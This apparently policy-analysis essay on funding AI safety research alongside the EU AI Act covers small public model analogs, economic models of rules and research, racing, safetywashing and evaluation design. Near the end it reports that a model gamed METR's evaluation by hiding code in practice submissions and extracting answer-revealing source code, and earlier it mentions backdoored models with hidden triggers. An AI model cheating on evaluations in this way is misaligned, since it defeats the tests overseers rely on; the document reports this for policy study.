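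This could help funders a lot, because no grant could otherwise buy access to an unprotected version of a commercial model. But each provider chooses its evaluators using its own published criteria. It can also offer access through an online interface, which is enough to test the model's behaviour but often not to study its inner workings. Providers don't have to give this access if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. A research group could therefore win a public grant and still not get the access it needs.

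### A proposal for small public models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a way around this problem. Any developer that releases a frontier model would have to publish a much smaller "analog" of it within one to three months. The developer would train the analog on the same data and then use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. It would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original, and anyone could download and study it under an open licence.

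Researchers could look for problems in the small model, develop fixes on it and pass them to the developer of the large one. The proposal would work well with public grants, which would pay for research on the model it supplies. University groups could also afford the computing power, since two experiments that the proposal cites each cost less than $80.

Those experiments used steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal signals that change its behaviour. In one, researchers studied a model with 0.5 billion parameters that misbehaved whenever it saw a hidden trigger, and found an adjustment that almost eliminated this misbehaviour. When they transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the rate of triggered misbehaviour in those models fell from about 100% to less than 5%. In the other, researchers transferred adjustments from models with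 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The transferred adjustments worked about as well as those made for the larger model.

In these steering experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the proposal, the original would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that a remedy would still work after such a large increase in size. One of the two experiments also comes from a team that included an author of the proposal. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. For example, a small model may not be capable enough to recognise that it is being tested, and would then be useless for studying models that do.

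The cost estimate also looks too low. The proposal estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including about $70,000 for the initial training, and compares this with 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. But if both models learn from the same data, the computing cost should be roughly proportional to their size, as the authors note, so an analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters would cost about 0.5% to 5% as much to train. The authors reply that the developer can reuse data and infrastructure from the larger project, but that saves little computing. For a $100 million training run, the analog might therefore cost between $500,000 and $5 million, which a developer of that size could still afford.

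Security is a more serious concern. Once a model is public, nobody can recall it, and its users can remove its safeguards. An analog of a model with dangerous biological knowledge might inherit some of that knowledge. The proposal would require a security evaluation before release, but the evaluation would depend on the same imperfect tests the research is meant to improve. A safer version might give approved researchers access on a secure public computer, but this would exclude most of the people who could have helped.

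The AI Act does not currently require providers to publish models, so the EU would probably need new legislation to make analogs compulsory. The proposal starts with a year of voluntary or subsidised releases. A public funder could use that year to pay for a few analogs and check whether remedies transfer before the requirement becomes law.

### Why two instruments may work better than one

The economic argument for combining rules with research comes from environmental policy. A factory's pollution harms other people, so the market produces too much of it. The market also produces too few cleaner processes, because their inventors face the same spillover problem as AI developers. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that markets fail to provide cleaner technology for these two separate reasons, and that a rule aimed at one is unlikely to correct both.

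An emissions tax or limit gives the factory a reason to pollute less, but the inventor still loses part of the benefit to competitors. The government could make the limit much stricter to encourage more invention, but factories would spend too much on existing technology in the meantime. A research subsidy helps the inventor but gives the factory no reason to stop using its old equipment. It is usually cheaper to use a rule for the pollution and a subsidy for the research.

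The same two failures affect AI safety. In environmental policy, Jaffe and colleagues expect a policy aimed directly at emissions to remain the most important single measure, ahead of research funding. They see research funding without such a policy as a second-best option for governments unwilling to regulate, and as a costly one if it replaces regulation.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the two policies can reinforce each other. Suppose a developer can choose how safe to make its model, and call the level of safety s. Each unit of safety is worth 8 to society. The total cost of reaching level s is cs²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The net benefit is therefore

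8s − cs²/2

The developer counts only 2 of the 8, perhaps because safer models attract some customers. It stops at s = 2/c, beyond which another unit would cost it more than 2. The best rule would make it continue to s = 8/c, where another unit costs 8. At first c is 2, and successful research lowers it to 1.

| Policy | Level of safety | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
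| Research alone | 2 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| Best rule alone | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 8 | 64 | 32 | 32 |

These figures leave out the cost of the research. Research adds 7 to the net benefit without a rule and 16 with one. The rule adds 9 without research and 18 with it. The two policies are therefore complements. If the research cost 10, it would be worth funding only alongside the rule.

The developer's incentives explain the difference. Without a rule, it uses the cheaper method to go from level 1 to level 2 and then stops, because it gains too little from going further. The rule makes it use the new method to reach level 8.

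### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the rule becomes stricter after the research succeeds. Suppose instead that the law fixes the level at 4 and nobody updates it. Research then lowers the cost of reaching that level from 16 to 8. This raises the net benefit by 8, from 16 to 24, which is only slightly more than the 7 that research adds without any rule.

With a weak fixed rule, the two policies become substitutes. If the law requires only level 2, the research raises the net benefit by only 2, from 12 to 14, because the developer would then choose level 2 even without the rule. In this example, research is worth more with a fixed rule than without it only if the rule requires a level above about 3.7. The case for funding research alongside the AI Act therefore depends heavily on Article 55's reference to the state of the art and on the AI Office's ability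 to enforce it.

The result also depends on how much of the benefit the developer counts. A developer that counted all 8 would choose the best level even without the rule. If it counted none, research alone would have no benefit because the developer would not use the new method. The case for combining research with rules is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, where developers have the least market incentive to take care.

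The calculation treats research as a way to lower costs, but research that improves testing can support the rule even more directly. Suppose c is still 2 and the AI Office can verify safety only up to level 2. It cannot enforce the best rule, so the net benefit is 12 instead of 16. Research that lets it verify level 4 raises the net benefit to 16. Without a rule, the same research adds nothing in this example, because the developer has no reason to change its behaviour. In reality, such tests could have some value even without enforcement, because customers might use the results to choose a safer product.

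Finally, the example assumes that each additional unit of safety is worth 8. If safety beyond level 4 had no value, research alongside the best rule would add only 8, just as it does when the rule is fixed at level 4. Nobody can measure the safety of a real model on a scale like this, so the numbers can't predict how much a European programme would achieve. They are useful mainly for showing what would make the two policies reinforce each other.

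### Lessons from energy research

Evidence from climate policy supports combining binding rules with research funding. A writer in Grist, an environmental news outlet, reports that several studies found carbon pricing with research support more cost-effective than either policy alone. But a carbon price is easier to apply than a safety rule, because a regulator can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, and no comparable unit exists for the danger of an AI model. The studies therefore support the general principle, but they are probably too optimistic a guide to how well a safety rule would work today. They also leave out one of the main benefits of safety research, which is that it would make the rule easier to enforce.

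Public research programmes have a mixed record. Assessments cited by Jaffe and colleagues found that the US breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes of the 1970s wasted enormous sums, while solar cell research in the same period brought significant benefits. In 2001 the US National Research Council reviewed two decades of government research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels. It found that only a handful of programmes had proved highly valuable, but that their benefits justified the whole portfolio.

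A European programme should therefore expect most of its projects to have little effect, spread its money over several approaches, and be able to stop projects that fail. Jaffe and colleagues observe that political support can make a bad programme hard to end, and that agencies often resist having their results measured. They recommend collecting standard information when a project begins, while it runs and when it ends. For safety research, this could include whether the AI Office or a developer ever used the result.

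The more successful energy programmes usually had many companies taking part, which helped them produce something of commercial value. That lesson applies well to research on safeguards, which developers will have to build into their products. It applies less well to research on tests, because a company that helps design a test can steer it away from its own weaknesses. Developers could still supply models and technical advice for research on tests, but they shouldn't choose what the tests measure.

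Governments also have to decide whether a stricter rule should wait for the research. In the worked example, suppose the law requires level 8 because legislators expect the research to succeed. If the research fails and c stays at 2, both the benefit and the cost are 64, so the net benefit is zero, which is worse than having no policy. But a government that waits for the research before setting any rule gives up the net benefit of 9 that the best rule would add in the meantime.

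A duty tied to the state of the art reduces this problem, because it applies immediately to existing methods and becomes stricter only when better ones are available. But it sets no deadline for progress. A fixed future target might push developers harder, but Jaffe and colleagues doubt that governments can credibly promise how strict they will be years from now. Governments can, however, commit money to research today, which gives them some influence over how soon the duty becomes stricter.

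### Would developers hide their advances?

A duty that rises with the state of the art gives developers a reason to avoid discovering anything that would raise it. In the worked example, the developer's own net benefit is 2s − cs²/2. Under the best rule, the developer loses 8 before the research. After the research succeeds and the duty rises from level 4 to level 8, it loses 16, even though society's net benefit doubles. If the rule had stayed at level 4, the discovery would have cut the developer's loss from 8 to zero.

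A fixed rule encourages the developer to find cheaper methods, but research does less for society because the duty never rises. An adjustable rule makes the best use of new methods but discourages the developer from looking for them. A developer that finds one by accident may prefer to use it quietly or not at all.

Reporting duties make it harder for a developer to use a better method secretly. Signatories must describe their evaluations and safeguards to the AI Office, including safeguards they intend to add to future versions of a model, and must keep records of why they chose a particular method. Secretly using a better one would therefore break their commitments. But the reports would not reveal an idea that a developer had abandoned early or a question it had decided not to study.

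Competition also gives developers some reason to disclose new methods. A developer that can apply a method more cheaply than its rivals may want it to become the standard, because the rivals would then have to pay more to comply. This incentive is weaker when a method would be equally expensive for everyone, and developers are most likely to keep such discoveries to themselves.

The AI Office could also encourage disclosure by delaying the higher duty. Suppose it waited two years before raising the duty when a developer revealed a new method, but raised it immediately when the discovery came from outside. Compared with shelving the idea, disclosing it would leave the developer better off by 8 in each of the first two years and worse off by 8 in each later year. A developer that expected outsiders to make the same discovery within four years would therefore have reason to disclose. The drawback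 is that society would have to wait two years for the higher level of safety.

Public research makes this bargain more attractive to the developer, because outsiders are likely to solve a problem sooner when more of them work on it. It also reduces the damage if the developer stays silent. A university group doesn't have to comply with the stricter duty that follows from its discovery, and The Future Society maintains that anyone with sound evidence can advance the state of the art. The best use of public money may therefore be research that would make developers' duties stricter without giving them anything to sell.

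## Could research funding weaken or replace binding rules?

The case for combining research with rules assumes that governments will keep the rules in place and that developers will use the research to make their models safer, but neither is certain. A government might treat a research programme as a reason to regulate less, and a developer with better safeguards might release more powerful models sooner. Some of the money could go to work that makes models more capable or that developers would have funded anyway. Researchers may also depend on the companies they study.

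### Research instead of restrictions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, recommends research partly because it could make some regulation unnecessary. CFG's *AI Preparedness* lists twenty policies for Europe that should work whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up. One of the six most urgent is research to harden models against misuse, which CFG says "reduces pressure for restrictive governance".

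The argument is mainly about open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply retrain it to ignore its safety training. If researchers find safeguards that survive such retraining, Europeans can keep running and adapting these models under their own laws. If they don't, CFG expects Europe to face a choice between dangerous models and restrictions that make it more dependent on foreign suppliers. CFG concedes that full protection may be technically impossible.

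CFG considers research on hardening open-weight models less urgent in a future where restrictions already limit access to them. This makes the research a substitute for the restrictions CFG has in mind, which would stop people from publishing or using a model. The AI Act's safety duties mostly work differently. A provider whose open-weight model carries systemic risk has to reduce that risk, and the research complements this duty because a safeguard that survives retraining would be one way to meet it. CFG's other recommendations fit this reading. It wants Europe to promote the Code of Practice as a global baseline, and it warns governments against picking only the policies they like.

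If safety research succeeded, needing fewer bans would be a benefit. But political pressure for binding rules may fall as soon as a government announces a research programme, years before anyone knows whether it worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of model brings benefits worth 6 a year and causes expected harm of 10, and that three years of research has a one in four chance of cutting the harm to 1. Restricting the model gives up the 6 but avoids the 10, so it leaves society better off by 4 a year. Leaving the model unrestricted during the research would therefore leave society worse off by 12 over the three years, without making success more likely. If the research succeeds, the government can lift the restriction, and society gains 5 a year from then on.

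The prospect of better safeguards is therefore a reason to review a restriction later, but not to postpone it. Postponement could be justified if the restriction were very hard to lift, or if it deprived researchers of the models they needed. However, withdrawing a published model is even harder than lifting a restriction.

Governments have previously used the need for more research as a reason to delay regulation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration argued that the United States needed to know more about acid rain before it ordered power stations to make large cuts in sulphur emissions, and Congress didn't require those cuts until 1990. Governments could easily make a similar argument about AI because many of the tests are immature. The AI Act partly answers this argument by tying its duty to test models to the state of the art, so the duty applies even before better tests exist. A duty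 whose start date depended on the results of a research programme would be a warning sign that research was being used to delay the rules.

### Safer releases, but more of them

When an activity becomes safer, people may do more of it or take less care, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* notes that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it. Competing AI developers have a stronger reason to take the extra risk, because a developer that doesn't may lose to one that does.

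Suppose each release of a new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n releases causes a disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

If each release carries a 2% risk, five releases give a total risk of 9.6%. If research halves the risk of each release to 1%, the total for five releases falls to 4.9%. But if developers respond by making twelve releases, the total is 11.4%, higher than before the research. Developers would have to more than double the number of releases to raise the total risk, since ten releases at 1% give almost the same total as five at 2%. A smaller increase would reduce the benefit of the research without reversing it.

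A rule that allows at most a 1% risk per release would not prevent total risk from increasing, because all twelve releases comply. A 5% limit on total risk would prevent this while still allowing two releases at 2% each, or five at 1%. Developers would still gain from the research but couldn't use it to exceed the limit. The Code of Practice assesses risk model by model, so it is closer to a per-release limit. Nobody can yet measure these probabilities well enough to enforce a numerical total, but the AI Office could at least ask how a provider's risk assessment changes when it releases models more often.

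A developer can also respond to safety improvements by releasing a more powerful AI system. In Modeling Cooperation's theoretical model, each company chooses between safety and performance, and a safety breakthrough lets it have more of either. If a company already pushes performance as far as it practically can, it can't go further, so the risk falls, but a company that has been holding back for safety reasons may now stop doing so. Small safety improvements are therefore most likely to reduce risk less than expected when companies are moderately careful.

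Developers probably hold back in some ways and not in others. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, so better security would presumably have allowed it to start sooner. But it also released a model to keep pace with OpenAI. Research is most likely to speed up a release when it addresses whatever is delaying that release.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

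*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), works out when a safety improvement raises the total risk. It models two states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state with enough knowledge can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Here e is "enmity", or how much each state minds the other winning. It is always below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

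In one of their examples, e is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. What the two states do depends on how risky the most powerful version is:

| Risk of the most powerful version | While one state is ahead | If the other catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait | Both deploy the weaker version |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the other waits | Both deploy the most powerful version |
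| Below about 17% | Both deploy the most powerful version they can | Both deploy the most powerful version |

Research that cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would lead both states to start using it. Under the example's parameters, the overall chance of disaster would then rise from about 4% to about 17%. Further safety improvements would lower that chance, because both states would already be using the most powerful version.

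A binding limit would prevent the jump. If both states had to keep the most powerful version off the market until its risk fell below 5%, the improvement from 21% to 16% would not change what they did, and the overall risk could stay at about 4%. But the limit has to bind both states. The AI Act covers models sold in Europe, so a developer could still respond to European research by moving faster elsewhere.

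Safety research is more likely to help when enmity between rivals is higher, because rivals who badly want to win deploy their most powerful technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Withholding results would be awkward for a European programme, since the AI Office and smaller developers need to see a method before it can become the state of the art. A funder could more easily support work on making less powerful versions safer.

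The paper is about states, and companies have less at stake than states when a rival wins. This suggests lower enmity and therefore more risk compensation, but the comparison is only approximate because a company doesn't fear a rival's product as a state fears a rival's weapon. The large jump also occurs partly because the states can choose among only a few versions of the technology. Modeling Cooperation presents a model that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also helped create, and considers a net rise in total risk in that model "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires two restrictive assumptions. A partial loss of the benefit is more plausible. The group adds that risk compensation is worse where there is no regulation, which is a reason to fund the research and keep the rules.

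### Subsidising developers in a race

Europe could also subsidise developers directly, for example with cheap time on public supercomputers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how such a subsidy affects safety. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the developer's chance of winning a prize, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster.

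The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here X is the computing power it spends on safety, and p is its model's performance, which grows with the computing power spent on performance, raised to the power β. A is the productivity of safety work, and α is how quickly safety improves with more computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as the model grows more powerful.

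For identical developers, cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both one half and a subsidy leads every developer to double its computing power for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16%, because the danger from the models grows faster than the extra safety work can offset.

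An enormous subsidy to a single developer can help, because the other developers then have no realistic chance of winning the race and the subsidised one can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy can intensify the race and reduce safety. Europe could hardly afford a large enough subsidy when OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. The result also assumes that a developer cares only about beating its rivals. A developer that valued a more powerful model for its own sake would spend some of the subsidy on performance even after it was certain to win.

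Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer works reliably only if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and only if the winner of the race is the only one who can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only slightly, the subsidy can make the rivals cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to compensate. If a developer is more careful because it fears a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise its less careful rival, because that rival feels less pressure to race once it is ahead.

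In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more readily when they were losing, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. The participants were not AI companies, but the result is consistent with the concern that rivals will cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a laggard is most dangerous when it strongly wants to win and is close enough to have a chance. Most European developers trail the American leaders, so a subsidy that turned a distant follower into a serious but still losing competitor could increase the risk.

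A minimum level of safety limits how developers can use a subsidy. With α at one half and θ at 1.5, a developer that doubles its model's performance needs eight times as much computing power for safety to keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster. Without a rule, it can choose not to add that computing power. With an enforceable minimum, a developer already at that minimum would have to spend part of the subsidy on safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future research look at contracts that give developers cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

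They tested these results numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them. They studied subsidies for computing power in general, so the results provide little evidence about grants to universities for safety research. The results still suggest that a European programme should be much more cautious about giving developers general computing subsidies than about funding outside researchers.

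### Safety research that makes models more capable

A funder that asks for safety research will also receive proposals for capability research presented as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing* that grant applicants have an incentive to describe their work this way. They asked whether common safety tests measure anything beyond a model's general capability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, including mathematics, medical questions and general reasoning. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using a statistical method that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings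 are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
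| Discrim-Eval | Treats people from different groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlated with capabilities at around 80% was hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests had this problem, which means a developer could improve its scores on them simply by training a larger model.

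The results also show why a programme can't assume that more capable models will be safer. The more capable models in the study were more likely to flatter the user and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Normal progress makes these problems worse, so they are better candidates for public money than problems the next generation of models will probably solve.

A project can be useful despite a high correlation. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it can still be a fair way to compare two methods on the same model. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too. The study cannot show how much a particular safety project helps capability research, because it compares finished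 models rather than the effects of individual discoveries.

The exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested, which included Llama 3 and Mixtral, are far behind today's best and the correlations may well have changed. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs once measured something distinct from capability but later became ordinary capability tests. A funder would therefore need new measurements on current models.

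A funder would also need to make the requirement binding. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues cite this as an example of developers ignoring test designers' advice. A grant agreement can make following the same advice a condition of payment, at least for the researchers it funds.

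Even real safety research can make models more capable, though Gan is uncertain by how much. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a reason to worry less. If each further gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a more capable developer will spend more on safety. But the same post acknowledges that advances spread to rivals through products, new employees, conversations and hacking, which weakens this effect. Published research spreads even faster. A public funder should therefore expect little extra safety spending if its projects also help every developer build more capable models.

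### Public money replacing private money

Crowding out occurs when a company cuts its own spending because it receives public money. Suppose a developer planned to spend EUR 10 million on safety research and receives a grant of EUR 4 million. If it then spends only EUR 7 million of its own, total spending is EUR 11 million, so the government has paid EUR 4 million for EUR 1 million of additional research.

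The best-known recent evidence on public research spending is fairly encouraging. The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to separate the effect of government funding from other influences. They found that more public funding for research and development led companies to spend more of their own money on it. Public contracts can have this effect because they help pay for laboratories and training that a company then uses for other projects, or because the company finds opportunities through the work that it wants to pursue.

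These reasons apply only partly to AI safety. A defence contractor may develop a product that it can sell to the government for decades, but an AI developer may have nothing to sell after a safety project. The largest developers also have more money than almost any grant could offer, so a lack of funds probably isn't holding back their safety research. The encouraging result is more relevant to small companies that make testing tools, especially if the AI Act creates customers for them.

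Tsoy's model shows how crowding out could happen even when the state pays no company directly. In its travel agency example, the provider's data covers 100 of the 300 examples that each agency wants, and the agency collects the other 200. If a public programme published enough general data to cover another 100, each agency would collect only 100, and the chatbots would be no safer.

If the law required 400, each agency would still have to reach 400, but public data would reduce the number it had to collect from 300 to 200. The saving might let the government raise the requirement without driving companies out of the market. If the government never raises it, taxpayers will only have reduced the industry's costs.

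Crowding out can affect people as well as money. If a public institute hires 50 safety researchers and 30 of them would otherwise have done similar work for developers, the field gains only 20. The other 30 may still be more useful in the public sector, where they can publish freely and help the AI Office. But counting all 50 as new capacity would overstate the programme's effect.

Public funding is least likely to crowd out developers' own spending when it supports research they would never fund, and most likely to do so when it pays for tests the law already requires. Correlations like those in the *Safetywashing* study can also help assess this risk, because if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, developers will probably reduce it anyway as they build better products.

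### Researchers who depend on developers

Public money can free researchers from relying on a developer's grants, but many will still need access to its models. Although the Code of Practice limits retaliation, providers choose their outside evaluators, so a research group may worry about being left out next time. It might describe a damaging result more cautiously or choose a less sensitive question. The change of question is harder to detect because the original study is never proposed.

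Jobs create a similar conflict of interest. A doctoral student on a public grant may hope to work for one of a handful of developers when the grant ends. Professors may want to keep good relations with companies that hire their students or give them free computing power. This argument rests on incentives, and some incentives encourage scrutiny, since a young researcher can also impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw in its model.

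Reputation can make the problem harder for a funder to spot. Ren and colleagues observe that people in the field often accept work as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even when it closely resembles ordinary capability research. Because the field is so small, grant reviewers may know the applicants, work with the same developers or hope to use the same models. Reviewers from neighbouring fields such as computer security could help, though they may know less about the latest models.

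The most direct remedy is to give researchers access that the developer doesn't control. They can do some of their work on open-weight models. For closed models, the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf, and some of these experts could come from publicly funded groups. But this power exists for supervision, so it would not let researchers study whatever interested them.

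A complete ban on ties with developers would be a mistake because it would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. It is more practical to have a second group with no ties to the developer repeat the most important results.

### What a grant agreement should require

A funder can deal with much of this in the terms of the grant, before the work begins:

- The programme's founding decision should state that no legal duty waits for its results. Teams that develop a usable test or safeguard should deliver it to the AI Office with enough documentation for someone else to run it.
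- Teams that propose a new safety test should report how closely its scores follow general capability on current models. Those that propose a new safeguard should compare results with and without it on the same model, and report any gain in capability.
- Developers should not receive money for work the law already requires. If one receives a grant for additional research, it should disclose its previous safety spending and agree not to reduce it.
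- Developers that receive subsidised computing power should commit to a level of safety that the AI Office can check, and lose the subsidy if they fall short.
- Researchers should disclose money, computing power, special access and job offers from developers. A developer may ask for a short delay to fix a security flaw, but it should have no veto over publication.

Some of these terms would be easy to evade. A developer could move employees into a department labelled "safety" to keep its reported safety spending constant, so the funder would need to define the baseline before the grant begins. Complying also takes time, so a university group with a small grant shouldn't have to produce the same paperwork as a company with billions in revenue. For small projects, a declaration of interests and a short account of possible capability gains would probably be enough.

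Grant terms can do little about risk compensation. Once a safety method is public, any developer, including one that never received a grant, can use it to justify a faster release. Funders can favour research that reveals dangers over research that removes an obstacle to release, but they will need both kinds. Only a rule that applies to every developer can stop safer methods from leading to higher total risk.

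## Which research would make the rules testable?

A safety rule is testable if someone other than the developer can find out whether the developer has complied. Several of the AI Act's duties are not fully testable yet, because the methods for measuring what a model can do, and how likely it is to cause harm, are unreliable. A funder that wants to change this can choose between projects by asking four questions:

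- Does a legal duty depend on the result?
- Would companies do the work anyway?
- Can outsiders do it without privileged access to a developer's models or records?
- How far would it also make models more capable?

A legal duty depends on a research project if the AI Office would need the result to decide whether a provider has complied. Developing a better test of models' hacking ability meets this condition, because the Act requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. A study of AI's effect on wages may be just as valuable to society, but it wouldn't help enforce the safety duties.

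A funder cannot observe what a company would have done without public money, so it has to judge from the company's incentives. Those incentives favour research that makes products more reliable over research that might prove a safety claim wrong.

Access to models matters because a grant can't buy it. The projects most relevant to the law often need the most access, since the Act's strictest duties concern the newest models, which are mostly closed. A funder shouldn't reject a project for that reason, but it should make sure access is agreed before it releases the money.

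Research projects differ in how much they could advance AI capabilities. A database of accidents, for example, carries much less risk of doing so than a set of hacking tasks that developers can train on.

### Two maps of the field

Researchers have already drawn up long lists of the research that is needed. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) presents one such list as a set of topics that scientists from rival companies and countries agree on. A committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted it from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and from the research agendas of companies and public institutes. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore in April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds.

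The first edition of the Singapore Consensus divides AI safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how to measure the likelihood and severity of harm. Development covers how to specify, build and check a safe system, and control covers how to monitor a system after release and intervene when it misbehaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds societal resilience as a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

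The contributors don't all agree on how to rank these topics, so the Consensus is more useful for listing research topics than for deciding which to fund first. In it, Casper and Mindermann warn that methods for overseeing very intelligent systems could also help companies build systems that people can no longer monitor, and that calling such work safety research may be misleading.

MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* describes interviews with 48 experts, who named the projects they thought would do most to reduce the risks from advanced AI within two years if money and talent were unlimited. Their 208 proposals cover eight domains, from technical research to international coordination and crisis preparedness. The interviewers later shared the results with large private funders.

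An unlimited budget makes people more imaginative, but it removes the choices a real funder has to make. The two-year limit favours work that can start quickly over slower work such as training doctoral students or designing a new chip.

Both maps include technical work on making models behave as intended, preparation for accidents, and ways for rivals to cooperate. Neither relies on a single breakthrough. Both drew on people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, RAND, the EU AI Office and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) may be more practical for deciding who should do the work, because it matches each unsolved problem with the people best placed to address it, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators.

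Risk assessment is the part of these lists most relevant to enforcement, because an authority has to measure a danger before it can require a company to reduce it.

### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. For example, a criminal group might want to shut down a hospital's computers but lack the skill to break into the network, which an AI model could supply.

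The evaluators turn that skill into tasks, perhaps by building a closed copy of a hospital network with several weaknesses. They give the model the tools a criminal would give it and let it try many times. They should also test a version without safeguards, since criminals might bypass them. They then compare the success rate with the threshold at which the provider must act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying the release.

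Test results can mislead in several ways. Tegmark and colleagues note that a test may measure skill at taking tests instead of the ability itself, or that its results may not carry over to the real world. For example, staff at a real hospital may notice an intruder. Some qualities, such as a tendency to deceive, are also hard to define well enough to measure.

Small choices in the test setup can change the score too. Casper and Mindermann therefore recommend that evaluators report which version of the system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities and what counted as success. Without these details, the AI Office could not tell whether two providers' scores differed because of their models or because of their tests.

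### Why tests fall behind

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of what AI models can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then calculates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its practice submissions to find out what the final test would check. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

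| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other scores supplied by OpenAI.

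How to score cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a company wants to know whether a model can do a programmer's job, cheating is a failure. But if the AI Office wants to know whether the model can break into a computer system, finding a hidden weakness in the test is evidence that it can. Researchers could design tests that record this ability separately. At present, a provider could choose the 11-hour figure, and a regulator would struggle to show that 270 hours was more accurate.

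Tests also become too easy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every four months. If that continued, the horizon would grow about 500-fold over a three-year research grant, and a test designed in the first month would be useless long before the grant ended.

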